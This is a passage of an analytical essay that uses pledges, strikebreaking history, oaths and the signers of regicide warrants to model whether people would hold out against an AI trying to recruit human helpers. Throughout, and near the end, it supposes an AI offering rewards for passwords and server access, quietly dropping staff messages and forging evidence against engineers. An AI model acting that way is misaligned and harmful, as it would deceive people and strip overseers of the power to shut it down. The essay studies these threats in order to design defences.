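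Even that figure overstates the pledge's effect. Nearly 2,000 of those people moved before the project reached its target, so they evidently didn't need the assurance. That leaves about 4,000 moves after the condition was met, or one for every five signatures. The project couldn't enforce the pledge, and by then some signers had waited more than a decade and had jobs, partners and children elsewhere.

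If people kept a pledge of loyalty at the same rate as the Free State Project's signers, a million signatures would produce only 200,000 loyal people. The running example with an even chance of an AI victory requires about 670,000. But people can keep a promise never to help an AI by doing nothing, whereas the Free State Project required its signers to act. The project is therefore a better guide to pledges of active resistance, such as a promise to strike or to shut down a machine.

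A march against AI development now depends on a pledge of this active kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international treaty banning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans. The pledge appears on *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Signers promise to march in Washington, but only if 100,000 people make the same promise. The organisers say they will try to give at least a month's notice. They argue that a large march can be very powerful, while a small one can send the wrong message. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 per cent of the target.

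People who discussed the pledge online disagreed about how large the first march should be. Some wanted to begin with 10,000 people, or with smaller marches in several cities, and one pointed out that the Moscow protests of 2011 grew from one rally to the next. The designer of the page answered that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, and would use up favours from famous people that the organisers could ask for only once. Another participant was willing to fly to Washington to join 100,000 people but probably not to join 10,000. Weber's experiments, in which groups coordinated better if they started small and grew, give some support to starting with a smaller march. But his groups grew by adding members who had seen earlier successes, and people deciding whether to join a second march would not have seen one if the first had failed.

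The missing deadline may be a bigger problem than the number. Without a deadline, the pledge can never fail, so signers have no date on which they are released, and nobody could offer them a refund bonus like the one Tabarrok proposed. Signing also requires almost nothing of people while the total is so far from the target, so the count is a poor guide to how many would travel.

Suppose the pledge did reach 100,000 signers. If they followed through only as often as the Hong Kong students who planned to march, about 18,000 would turn up, and at the German rate about 31,000 would. The organisers set the threshold to avoid crowds that small. Announcing that 100,000 people were coming might even reduce turnout further, because similar news kept students at home in Hong Kong. The organisers could reduce this risk by asking each signer to pay for travel in advance, or by telling people that they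 expect many signers not to come.

In 2026 campaigners also asked the heads of AI companies to agree to pause development if every other major lab did the same. This conditional promise removes the fear of pausing alone and prevents any company from racing ahead while the others wait. But a chief executive who expects at least one rival to refuse can agree without giving anything up, so agreeing is weak evidence of willingness to stop. It would be stronger evidence if the companies also agreed on which labs count as major and how inspectors would check that training had stopped.

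### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense was pressing AI companies to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

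Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to refuse as well. They accuse the government of trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026). They say this can work only if nobody knows where the others stand, and that they wrote the letter to let everyone know.

The number of signers grew quickly. The Decoder's early count was 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that on 27 February the total had passed 200 and the Pentagon was still negotiating with both companies. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half of all signers giving their names. By 10 March the total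 was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

Meanwhile, the government made an example of Anthropic when the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". The designation shocked many people in Silicon Valley, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Within days, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement respected the same two limits, so people can dispute whether it gave in. But it had settled separately while the government was punishing a rival for holding out. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy. Employees of the rival companies also supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

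The signers' reasoning fits a stag hunt, in which each company would refuse if it were sure the others would too. But the companies may have been playing a different game. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon with more business to give its rivals, which made agreeing more attractive to them, and knowing Anthropic's position gave them no reason to refuse too. Mohseni's competing suppliers face the same temptation. One case can't settle which description is right, since OpenAI may have had other reasons for signing, and nobody has shown that officials set out to divide the companies.

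The letter was also a weak test of what assurance can do. It showed each company what some of its rival's employees thought, but the employees couldn't commit their employers to anything. It had no threshold, and signers didn't promise to resign or stop work if their companies went ahead. OpenAI's managers had little reason to see it as a threat from their own staff, because most of the signers worked at Google.

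Google later made a deal with the Pentagon as well. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that organised opposition among its staff was mostly limited to another open letter, with about a thousand signatures. In 2018, employee protests had led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. One person Fortune interviewed said the company had learned from that episode and had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. The citizens in Cason and Mui's experiment resisted together much more often when they could send each other messages. An AI that ran a company's communications could cut off such messages without closing any channels, by delivering some and losing others.

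## Historical evidence: strikes and strikebreakers

Strikers have often faced a choice much like the defector's. If the employer looks likely to win, a worker can hold out and risk losing her job, or go back early and keep it. Each worker who goes back makes the strike more likely to fail. Thousands of strikes are on record, so researchers can study how often workers went back early and what happened afterward.

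Some strikebreakers are outsiders whom the employer hires to replace the strikers, and others are union members who cross the picket line. An outsider may have no stake in the strike and owe the strikers nothing. A member who crosses would share in any pay rise the strike wins, but weakens the strike for personal gain. She is therefore much closer to someone who would rather humanity won but helps the AI. Most of the statistics, however, are about outsiders.

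### How often employers used replacements

In 1886 the US Bureau of Labor began sending agents around the country to ask employers and workers about every strike since 1881. Rosenbloom (1998), in *Strikebreaking and the Labor Market in the United States, 1881–1894*, analysed more than 2,000 of these strikes. Employers used strikebreakers about as often in booms as in slumps, and about as often in small cities as in large ones. Strikebreaking varied more by industry, and was less common in mining and construction than in printing and transport. Bittarello (2019), in *Essays on Labor History*, repeated the analysis with nearly 16,000 records and found a broadly similar pattern. Rosenbloom (1996), an earlier version of the 1998 paper, reports that strikebreakers greatly reduced the workers' chances of winning, after allowing for other differences between strikes.

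In *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*, Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022) measured how replacement workers affected the outcomes of 4,528 strikes in 17 states from 1881 to 1886. Workers won at least some of their demands in 53 per cent of the strikes. Employers hired replacements in about 40 per cent, and those strikes were about 33 percentage points less likely to succeed, whether the replacements were local or came from far away.

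Workers who kept working during a strike did less harm, and few did so. In the median strike, 98 per cent of the workforce took part. Strikes with lower participation than that were about 8 percentage points less likely to succeed, and those that fewer than half the workers joined were about 11 points less likely.

The 33-point figure is probably too high. Employers had more reason to hire replacements when they meant to fight to the end, and they might have won many of those strikes anyway. Bittarello also points out that the Bureau counted only the new employees who were still there when a strike ended. Strikebreakers who were sent home when an employer settled don't appear in the records, so the data may miss strikes that workers won despite strikebreaking.

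Employers didn't need to replace every striker. Between 1870 and 1900 they hired more than half a million strikebreakers, about one for every nine strikers.

A century later, large American employers used replacements less often. Cramton and Tracy (1998), in *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*, searched newspapers and trade journals for reports on 312 strikes of the 1980s, all by groups of at least 1,000 workers:

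| | No replacements | Temporary replacements | Permanent replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strikes | 85.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Average length of strike | 32 days | 70 days | 217 days |
| Average operating capacity during the strike | 43% | 67% | 56% |

Employers who hired replacements filled around two-fifths of the jobs on average. Some of the longest strikes had effectively ended, because the employer had a new workforce and had stopped negotiating, so the long strikes don't show that replacements made strikers more stubborn. It is also unclear how much employers gained. One study that Cramton and Tracy describe found that firms with permanent replacements got better terms, but the result reverses if strikes that ended without a contract are left out.

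The threat of replacement may have affected unions more than the actual hiring of replacements. After President Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981, unions believed that private employers would feel free to do the same. Instead of striking, they increasingly kept their members at work under expired contracts and pressured employers by slowing down or following every rule to the letter. Cramton and Tracy estimate that the growing use of replacements explains about half of the 1980s shift in bargaining that other factors leave unexplained. If people expected an AI to find willing helpers, they might similarly be discouraged from resisting it before it had recruited anyone.

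### What the law rewards

How much a worker gains by crossing a picket line depends on who has the jobs afterwards. In *Mackay Radio* (1938), the US Supreme Court accepted that an employer could fill strikers' jobs and keep the replacements after the strike. Replaced strikers have a claim on later vacancies, but they may wait years for one. Each striker therefore has a reason to go back before somebody else takes her job.

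Employers have also rewarded strikers directly for returning to work. Workers at Erie Resistor, a manufacturer in Pennsylvania, went on strike in 1959, and the company offered 20 extra years of seniority to replacements and to strikers who returned. The extra years would protect them from future layoffs at the expense of those who stayed on strike. By mid-June, 23 strikers from a workforce of 478 had gone back. Another 64 followed within a week, and when the total reached 125, the union gave in. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that such offers were illegal.

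In *TWA v. Flight Attendants* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the airline could refuse to give senior strikers back the jobs that junior colleagues had kept or gained by crossing the picket line. When the flight attendants went on strike in 1986, TWA told them that those who worked could bid for the posts and home bases that strikers had left, and could keep them afterwards. The strike collapsed after 72 days. By then about 1,280 of some 6,300 attendants had either never stopped working or come back, and TWA had hired about 2,350 new ones. It had room for only 197 of the roughly 5,000 who had held out.

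Justice William Brennan explained in dissent why this differs from hiring outsiders. The threat of outside replacements puts pressure on strikers as a group, whereas TWA's promise gave each striker a chance to get ahead at the others' expense. The promise was a side payment that consisted of the strikers' own jobs.

The ruling raised the chance that the reward is delivered, which is k in the analysis of an AI's offers. Suppose a junior attendant who crosses the picket line gains 50 by keeping her job if the strike fails, and loses 30 through her colleagues' anger if it succeeds. If there is an even chance that a senior striker will displace her afterwards, she does better on average by crossing once the strike is more than about 55 per cent likely to fail. If she is sure to keep the job, the threshold drops to 37.5 per cent. But these incentives have limits, since about four-fifths of the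 TWA attendants stayed on strike to the end.

### The British miners' strike of 1984–85

The National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) won national strikes in 1972 and 1974. In March 1984 the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's state-owned mines, announced cuts that would cost about 20,000 jobs, and miners in Yorkshire and Scotland walked out. The union's rules required a ballot of all members before a national strike, and members had rejected strikes in three ballots since the start of 1982. The union's leaders, under its president, Arthur Scargill, instead endorsed separate strikes in each area. In April a conference of delegates decided against a national ballot. Opponents of a ballot argued that miners at secure pits had no right to vote away other men's jobs.

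Nottinghamshire's pits were productive and seemed safe from closure. Miners there held their own vote, in which 73 per cent opposed a strike, and most of them went on working. Opinion polls that spring suggested the strike's supporters might have won a national ballot. Nobody can know whether Nottinghamshire's miners would have accepted the result, but without a national ballot, a miner who wanted to work could say he had never agreed to stop. Working miners also persuaded the courts that the NUM had broken its own rules. When the union refused to pay a fine for defying the courts, a court ordered the seizure of its funds.

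In the areas that had joined the strike, few miners went back at first. The Board and the police began to bring individuals into pits where everyone else was on strike. In a large operation in August, police escorted a single man to work at Easington in County Durham.

Miners first returned to work in large numbers in November. The union of pit deputies, whose safety work was legally required at every mine, had voted to strike but settled with the Board in late October. The Board then offered a Christmas bonus and holiday pay, worth several hundred pounds, to miners who were back by 19 November. Thousands returned each week, and the Board publicised the numbers. Fewer went back after the deadline. Returns picked up again in the new year, after the energy secretary, Peter Walker, announced there would be no power cuts in 1985.

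These returns fit the theory that people change sides when the reward rises or the other side looks more likely to win. But the bonus and the deputies' settlement came within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The drop after the deadline suggests that the bonus had some influence, although it may only have brought forward returns that would have happened anyway.

At the end of February the Board announced that more than half of the miners were at work, but the union disputed this figure. On 3 March delegates voted by 98 to 91 to end the strike without an agreement. About 93 per cent of the miners in South Wales were still on strike.

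The argument for joining the winner doesn't easily explain why the South Wales miners stayed on strike. By February almost everyone could see that the Board would win, and one man's return would have made no difference to the result. A miner who went back immediately got his wages but also faced his neighbours' disapproval, and he would go on living among them whoever won. Their disapproval therefore remained a deterrent as defeat came closer, whereas a punishment that depended on the strikers winning would have become less of a threat. Many of the men may also have stayed out because they thought it was right.

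In 1985, Nottinghamshire's miners voted to leave the National Union of Mineworkers and joined South Derbyshire's miners in forming a rival, the Union of Democratic Mineworkers. Many believed that working through the strike had protected their pits from closure. In 1992, the government announced that it would close 31 of the 50 remaining collieries, including several in Nottinghamshire, and the new union's president, Roy Lynk, staged an underground sit-in. The National Coal Board had paid the working miners' wages and bonuses on time, but no court could make the winning side keep their pits open in return for their help.

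### How unions hold their members

Union backing seems to help strikers win. Bittarello compared 3,191 union-supported strikes with 2,172 strikes that had no union support, all from 1881 to 1886. In an ordinary statistical comparison, union strikes were 12 percentage points more likely to succeed. This understates the effect if unions take on tougher employers, so Bittarello also estimated it using the locations of branches of the Knights of Labor, a national workers' organisation. The Knights opened branches mainly where they could recruit, not where a strike looked easy to win. By this method, union backing raised the success rate from about 40 to 71 per cent and cut the share of strikes in which workers lost their jobs from 56 to 34 per cent. The estimate depends on the assumption about where the Knights opened branches, and it doesn't show which of a union's methods made the difference.

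A strike vote shows workers how many of their colleagues are willing to act and gives the minority a reason to join them. The miners' strike suggests what can happen without a vote, but it is only one case, with nothing to compare it to.

Strike pay helps strikers who would otherwise have to return to work to feed their families. Isaac and colleagues find that strikes with financial support succeeded more often, though donors may have favored strikes that looked promising. A strike can last without regular strike pay. The NUM paid none, and the government still deducted £15 a week from the benefits of strikers' families as if they were receiving it, but community kitchens and donations kept many families going for a year.

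Olson thought that large unions depended on compulsion. In a closed shop, the employer may hire only union members, so the union can threaten a strikebreaker's livelihood by expelling her. Congress banned closed shops in 1947. American unions can still fine members who cross a picket line, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that a member may resign during a strike and then go to work without a fine. Members can therefore easily escape the formal penalties when the union most needs them. There is little good evidence on how well such penalties worked where they were stronger.

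Strikers have relied more on contempt to deter strikebreakers. Isaac and colleagues trace how, after a wave of strikes in 1877, the word "scab" gained force as a name for people who put themselves before their fellow workers. Workers sometimes refused to break even the strikes of strangers. In 1881 the owners of a foundry in Newark brought in 50 men from New York, who refused to work when they learned of the strike and demanded a day's pay for the journey.

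Local policing affected how much pressure strikers could apply. In New York, where police clubbed strikers and escorted strikebreakers through picket lines, hiring replacements reduced a strike's chance of success by about 35 percentage points. In Chicago the reduction was about 21 points. Chicago's mayor, Carter Harrison, chose police commanders who sympathised with workers and sometimes let crowds confront strikebreakers. This is fair evidence that social pressure and intimidation work. However, the two cities differed in other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of fear.

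Violence often hurt the strikers' cause. About a third of the strikes in Cramton and Tracy's study involved violence, and it was more common when employers hired replacements. At the Homestead steelworks in Pennsylvania in 1892, strikers defeated private guards in a battle that killed at least ten people. The state militia then moved in, replacements took the jobs, and the union never recovered there. In November 1984, two striking miners in South Wales killed David Wilkie, a taxi driver, by dropping a concrete block onto his car as he drove a man to work. The killing reduced public sympathy for the strike.

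Ostracism and violence both require people to know who has crossed the picket line. A miner who returned to work during a strike rode through the pickets in a bus, but someone can rent servers to an AI from home, where others are less likely to notice.

### Strikebreakers' own reasons

Some people broke strikes because the strikers had shut them out. *African-American Strikebreaking from the Civil War to the New Deal* (Whatley, 1993) lists 141 American strikes between 1847 and 1929 in which Black workers served as strikebreakers. Many unions refused to admit them, and breaking a strike was often a way into a better job. Wages on southern farms were 40 to 50 per cent below those in the North, and northern employers sent recruiters south.

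Employers deceived some of these recruits with advertisements that didn't mention a strike. But Whatley finds that most were experienced industrial workers who knew what they were doing. When the American Railway Union, which excluded Black workers, struck in 1894, Black strikebreakers founded an "Anti-Railway Union". White workers broke many more strikes than Black workers did, and Whatley cites historians who think people at the time exaggerated the number of Black strikebreakers because they were more conspicuous.

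By excluding workers, unions weakened their main weapon against strikebreaking, the threat of ostracism, because it meant little to people they had never admitted. In the running example, a person who helps the AI faces a sanction of 40 if humanity wins. If half of that sanction were the loss of friends and standing, someone who had neither would face only 20, and p*, the chance of an AI victory above which defecting is the better choice, would fall from 0.615 to 0.444.

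Some unions learned from lost strikes that excluding workers made it easier for employers to use them as strikebreakers. The Sons of Vulcan, an ironworkers' union, admitted no Black members until Black workers from Richmond, Virginia, broke its strike in Pittsburgh in 1875. In 1881 its successor voted to admit them and set out to organise the Richmond ironworkers so that employers couldn't use them again. A government that feared an AI's recruiters might likewise protect itself better by helping people with few ties to their society than by threatening them.

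### Unions at AI companies

About 1,200 employees of Google DeepMind in London will soon vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) attributes much of the campaign to anger at the Israeli military's use of the company's technology. The organisers want a contract that lets staff refuse on ethical grounds to work on certain projects, such as systems that automate killing. DeepMind's lawyers say a union may bargain over matters like hours and holiday pay, but not over which projects people work on.

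A recognised union could do more than an open letter such as "We Will Not Be Divided", because it could organise a strike and support the strikers. A contractual right to refuse a project would also help researchers who object to it but don't want to risk their jobs by saying so.

DeepMind's researchers have unusual leverage for now because their skills are scarce, and the company is so anxious to keep them that it hasn't laid anyone off for years. Isaac and colleagues found fewer strikebreakers in remote mining regions, perhaps because bringing them there was expensive, and DeepMind would have similar trouble finding replacements. But the organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can say that automation will replace researchers too. An AI company could then break a strike by using its own AI to do the strikers' work.

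Pay also discourages solidarity. A participant in *What if AI safety employees unionised*, an online discussion, doubted that many employees would give up shares they receive only if they stay. The participant also noted that people who resign in protest lose their bargaining power with the company. Strikers avoid this because they intend to return.

These unions would be much less useful against an AI acting on its own, because unions exert pressure by refusing to work for an employer, and in a conflict with an AI the employer might be on the human side. A strike could even help the AI by removing the people who monitor it. British miners often kept safety crews working during strikes so the pits wouldn't flood, and AI researchers would need a similar arrangement. A union could still protect members who reported an AI's offers, and warn other members.

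### Losing a strike and losing to an AI

An employer that defeats a strike usually still needs workers and may face another strike, so it has reasons to offer them tolerable terms. Even the air traffic controllers whom President Reagan dismissed could reapply for their jobs from 1993, when President Clinton lifted the ban on hiring them. An AI that could run the economy by itself would not have these reasons.

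Strikers who lose can try again. British miners lost a long dispute in 1926, when many in Nottinghamshire returned to work early and formed a breakaway union. That union rejoined the main one in 1937, and Nottinghamshire miners were among those who won the strikes of 1972 and 1974. Someone who holds out in a losing strike may therefore be protecting her reputation, and her union's, for the next one. If an AI's victory were permanent, nobody would have that reason to hold out against it.

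Other differences suggest that people would be slower to join an AI than to cross a picket line. Strikebreaking is normally legal, many people regard it as a right, and the strikebreaker may only want to pay the rent. Almost everyone would condemn knowingly helping an AI to defeat humanity. The share of people willing to do so could therefore be smaller than the fifth of TWA's attendants who worked during their strike. But an AI might need only a few people, whereas the airline needed thousands to keep flying.

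## Historical evidence: oaths and irreversible commitments

A striker who changes her mind can usually go back to work. Revolutionaries have often tried to stop their friends from turning back, because they feared those friends would make peace with the old government. They had everyone swear an oath, sign a public document or take part in something the other side would never forgive.

### Why giving up a choice can help

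Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, describes how people can gain by limiting their own choices, because "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Pecorino, in *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, quotes Schelling's example of an army with a bridge behind it. Suppose the defenders lose 10 by retreating and 30 by fighting, while the attackers gain 10 if the defenders retreat and lose 20 if they fight. While the bridge stands, the defenders would retreat if attacked, so the attackers advance. If the defenders burn the bridge, they would have to fight. The attackers can see this, so they stay where they are and the defenders lose nothing.

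An AI that expected to win might not care how determined any one person was. But people on that person's own side would also see an irreversible commitment. In a stag hunt, someone who plainly can't change sides slightly reduces the others' doubt about who will hold out.

Oaths, signatures and unforgivable acts change different terms of the defector's payoff. Breaking an oath brings guilt and lost standing, which is an immediate penalty (E) that doesn't depend on who wins. A public signature tells the AI whom to punish, so it lowers A, the value of a loyal person's life if the AI wins. An unforgivable act lowers k, the chance that the AI delivers a reward, perhaps to zero. The table uses the usual expected reward of 25 and sanction of 40:

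| Commitment | Term changed | Gain from defecting at p = 0.65 | Gain at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.25 | 18.5 |
| An oath that costs 10 to break | E | −7.75 | 8.5 |
| A signature, if the AI would take 15 from loyal signers but spare defectors | A | 12 | 32 |
| An act the AI would never forgive | k | −14 | −4 |

The oath deters defection until the AI's chance of winning reaches about 77 per cent, and the unforgivable act deters it unless the AI is certain to win. The signature makes defection more tempting, as any threat against loyal people does, unless signing also convinces the AI that the signer isn't worth having. Signing may still make her resist harder, since it raises her preference for a human victory from 100 to 115.

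### Oaths

On 20 June 1789 the deputies of France's commoners found their meeting hall locked. They moved to an indoor tennis court in Versailles and swore not to separate until France had a constitution. Everyone who signed the oath supported it except Joseph Martin-Dauch, who wrote "opposing" beside his name. Three days later Louis XVI ordered the deputies to leave their hall, but they stayed.

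The king could easily have arrested a few stubborn deputies, but arresting nearly six hundred would have been much harder. Unlike an assurance contract, their oath was binding however many people swore it, but each deputy could see how many others had sworn. Whether the oath kept them together is less clear, since they had already been defying the king for days and might have stayed without it.

People differ in how firmly they feel bound by an oath. *The Price of Revolution* (Patrick, 2017) describes Jacques Chevalier, a poor farmer who sat in the Convention, the assembly that tried Louis XVI in the winter of 1792–93. As a local official, Chevalier had sworn allegiance to the nation, the law and the king. He felt that this oath still bound him whatever the king had done, and he took no part in the trial. Tackett's *The Crisis of March 1793 and the Origins of the Terror* reports that Louis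 disavowed his own oaths to the constitution in a handwritten note when he tried to flee in June 1791. One deputy, Girault, excused Louis on the grounds that the king already owed his people a different kind of duty and could not honestly have sworn.

The American general Benedict Arnold signed an oath of allegiance to the United States in May 1778, as Congress required of its officers. A year later he was secretly offering his services to Britain. He wanted £20,000 for handing over West Point, the fortress that controlled the Hudson River, and £10,000 whatever happened. The British agreed to the £20,000, but their agent, John André, could guarantee only £6,000 if the plan failed. It failed in September 1780, when American militiamen caught André with papers about the fort. The Americans hanged André, but Arnold escaped to a British ship. Britain paid Arnold the £6,000 and £315 in expenses,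 made him a brigadier general, and later gave pensions to his wife and children.

Britain had a good reason to pay Benedict Arnold because it hoped other American officers would follow him. An AI that had already won would lack that reason. Arnold had made sacrifices for the American cause, including two serious leg wounds, but he was in debt and believed Congress had treated him badly. His case shows that money and resentment can lead someone to break an oath, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, since many officers swore the same oath and kept it.

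In experiments, the economists Nicolas Jacquemet, Stéphane Luchini and their colleagues asked volunteers to sign an oath to tell the truth before playing games for money. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (2018), the oath raised successful coordination by nearly half. People sent more truthful messages, and recipients trusted them more. This matters for a stag hunt, where ordinary declarations of loyalty prove little. In *Leveraging the Honor Code* (2022), the oath raised cooperation by about a third in a game about contributing to a common project.

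*Who'll Stop Lying under Oath?* (2020), an experiment on tax evasion, is less encouraging. The oath led some people who would have under-reported part of their income to report all of it, but it didn't reduce the number who lied as much as they could. An oath might work best on people who would otherwise hedge by giving an AI a little help, and worst on someone like Arnold.

The wording used with an oath may matter as well. In *Truth Telling under Oath* (2019), the oath cut lying by about half when the instructions called it lying, and had a weaker effect when they used neutral language. People might therefore be more likely to keep a pledge that names particular acts, such as sharing a password, than a general promise to be loyal. All these volunteers made their choices soon after signing and with small sums at stake, whereas Arnold had a year to reconsider before he first wrote to the British.

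### Signatures that the enemy can read

The 56 signers of the American Declaration of Independence pledged to one another "our Lives, our Fortunes and our sacred Honor". Britain could treat each signature as evidence of treason, a capital crime. Most signed in August 1776, but Congress did not publish their names until January 1777, after American victories at Trenton and Princeton. The delay worked like an escrow, sparing the signers some danger while their side looked weakest.

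Declaring independence also made the Americans more useful allies. France had little reason to risk a war for colonists who might soon make peace with their king. Congress gave up the chance of an easy reconciliation when it declared independence, and France agreed to an alliance in 1778.

The signers could still return to the British side, because Britain was willing to forgive them. In November 1776 its commanders offered a pardon to any American who would swear obedience to the king within sixty days. At about the same time, British forces captured Richard Stockton, a signer from New Jersey, and held him in harsh conditions. Another signer, John Witherspoon, wrote that Stockton had accepted the British terms and promised to keep out of American affairs. Historians still argue about how far Stockton gave in. The British captured several other signers during the war but hanged none of them.

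The 59 men who signed Charles I's death warrant in January 1649 had more to fear. When Charles's son took the throne in 1660, Parliament excluded most of the surviving signers from its general pardon. The new government executed nine signers and dug up the corpses of three more, including Oliver Cromwell, to hang them. Others fled as far as Switzerland and New England. In 1662 George Downing, the king's envoy in the Netherlands, seized three signers there and sent them back to England to be executed. Downing had once served as a chaplain in the regiment of one of them, John Okey.

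Even so, one signer earned a pardon by helping the royalists. In April 1660 Richard Ingoldsby captured John Lambert, a republican general who was trying to prevent the king's return. Ingoldsby was also knighted, and said that Cromwell had forced him to sign by gripping his hand.

The death warrant also didn't bind people who hadn't signed it. One of them was George Monck, who commanded the republic's army in Scotland. He marched it to London and arranged the return of Charles II, who made him a duke. In a conflict with an AI, thousands of people might similarly commit themselves irreversibly and still lose because one official with the right access had made no such commitment.

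### The vote on Louis XVI

The trial of Louis XVI tied hundreds of politicians to a single act. Patrick writes that it was the only time a revolutionary assembly required every deputy to vote on a major constitutional issue. The Convention published each deputy's vote, and more than 40 per cent of the deputies also published explanations. Of the 748 deputies, 707 voted on the king's guilt, and all of them found him guilty. The vote on his punishment was much closer. University of Exeter's *The Execution of Louis XVI* gives the result as 387 to 334 for death.

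Some deputies had wanted France's electoral assemblies to make the final decision, partly so that the public would share responsibility for an irrevocable sentence. The Convention rejected the idea, so responsibility stayed with individual deputies whom royalists could identify. On 20 January 1793, the day before the king's execution, a former royal guard murdered Louis-Michel Le Peletier, a deputy who had once opposed capital punishment. Marat, the radical journalist and deputy, wrote that the motive was Le Peletier's vote for the king's death.

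Philippe Le Bas, another deputy who had voted for death, wrote to his father on the same day that the roads were broken behind them and they would have to go forward whether they wanted to or not.

The deputies went forward but did not stay united. In July 1794, some who had voted for the king's death helped to overthrow Le Bas's friend Robespierre, and Le Bas killed himself. The deputies' shared guilt deterred them from joining the king's side because they had reason to fear a royal victory, but it gave them no reason to trust one another and did not stop them from sending each other to the guillotine.

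Voting to execute Louis XVI did not permanently rule out serving the monarchy. When the monarchy returned, the dead king's brother, Louis XVIII, needed Joseph Fouché, who had voted for the execution and had since run Napoleon's police. He made Fouché his own minister of police in July 1815, but dropped him within three months, once he was no longer useful. A law of January 1816 then banished the regicides who had supported Napoleon's brief return to power, and Fouché died in exile.

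It might be even harder to become unforgivable to an AI than to a king. A king may want revenge for his brother, but an AI that cared only about what people could do for it would have no reason to hold a grudge. It could make an offer even to the engineer who had fought it hardest, if she had a password it needed.

She might do better to give up the password. Without access to the data centre, she would have little to offer the AI, however forgiving it is and however likely it is to win. But she may also lose the power to shut the system down. An organisation could reduce that problem by allowing any engineer to stop a system while requiring several to approve giving it new powers.

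### What a member would lose by betraying the group

Groups can also hold people by making membership hard to acquire and valuable to keep. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone explained why some religious groups make demands that seem to leave everybody worse off, such as strange clothes, restricted diets or the loss of outside friends. A group that relies on its members' efforts suffers from free riders, and these demands drive many of them away.

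Suppose a group's help is worth 60 to a devoted member and 20 to a half-hearted one. A rule that imposes a burden of 30 on each member makes the half-hearted leave. If the group then works better and its help becomes worth 100 to those who remain, each of them ends up with 70, which is 10 more than before, although the rule itself produces nothing. Such rules also make life outside the group less rewarding, so members put more of their time into the group.

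In surveys of American churchgoers, Iannaccone found, as he expected, that members of stricter denominations attended more often, gave more money and belonged to fewer outside organisations. Surveys can't establish whether strict rules made members more committed or more committed people joined strict churches, though in his theory this sorting is part of how the rules work. Secular groups may benefit less from strict rules. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), the anthropologist Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 American communes of the nineteenth century. Religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, but secular ones did not.

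Iannaccone and Berman, in *Religious extremism*, apply the theory to violent sects and play down the importance of militant theology. Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, then use it to explain suicide attacks. They argue that finding somebody willing to die is less difficult than making sure that none of the other people who have to know about the plan betray it. Eli Berman later called this the "defection constraint", meaning that a group can attempt only what its members would not betray for the reward on offer.

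The more damage an attack would do, the harder it is to keep members from betraying it. Suppose that a member who informs on the group loses friends, schooling and medical care worth $50,000 to her. If an attack would cost the government $10,000, the government has no reason to pay her enough to betray the plan. If it would cost $10 million, the government could offer her $1 million, twenty times what she would lose, and still save $9 million. A loosely organised group may therefore manage small attacks but not large ones. A group that screens out uncommitted people by demanding sacrifices, and gives the rest services they can't get elsewhere, can attempt larger attacks.

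Berman and Laitin tested this against data on attacks in the Middle East. Radical religious groups that also provided services such as education and welfare killed more people and chose suicide attacks more often. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, carried out peaceful activities for 15 years before it sponsored a militia, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Radical, Religious, and Violent* (2022), a review of Berman's book. That order fits the theory. However, few such groups exist, and a group with money and capable managers might be good at both running clinics and planning attacks, even if the clinics did nothing for loyalty.

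An AI that relied on human helpers would face the same constraint, because any of them could report it. The more dangerous its plan, the more the authorities could afford to pay an informer, who would also escape punishment. To protect a large plan, the AI would have to promise its helpers more, tell fewer of them what they were doing, or find people who believed in its cause. Teams that guard important systems could likewise try to make membership too valuable for members to risk losing.

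### What commitment costs

Governments often make loyalty oaths compulsory, which makes them much less informative. Tackett writes that more than 25,000 French parish clergy refused to swear unrestricted loyalty to the new regime after it reorganised the Church. Their refusal showed that they took oaths seriously, but it wasn't evidence of a plot, because a plotter could simply have sworn. Local authorities illegally drove many of the priests from their parishes anyway, and in August 1792 the national assembly ordered them to take a civic oath or face deportation. A compulsory oath against helping AI would likewise mainly catch people with scruples about its wording.

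Betrayal by people who had seemed fully committed can also make a group turn on itself. In the spring of 1793 General Charles-François Dumouriez, who commanded France's northern army, made a pact with the Austrians and planned to march on Paris. His soldiers refused to follow him, which limited the damage to the army, but trust suffered much more. The deputies had recently honoured Dumouriez for his victories, and one of them, Jacques Pinet, now wrote that traitors surrounded them. In those weeks the Convention created the revolutionary tribunal and local surveillance committees, and ended its own members' immunity from arrest. Tackett attributes these measures to both fear and the military situation. An AI could produce a similar panic without recruiting anybody, by forging evidence against the engineers it most wanted to remove.

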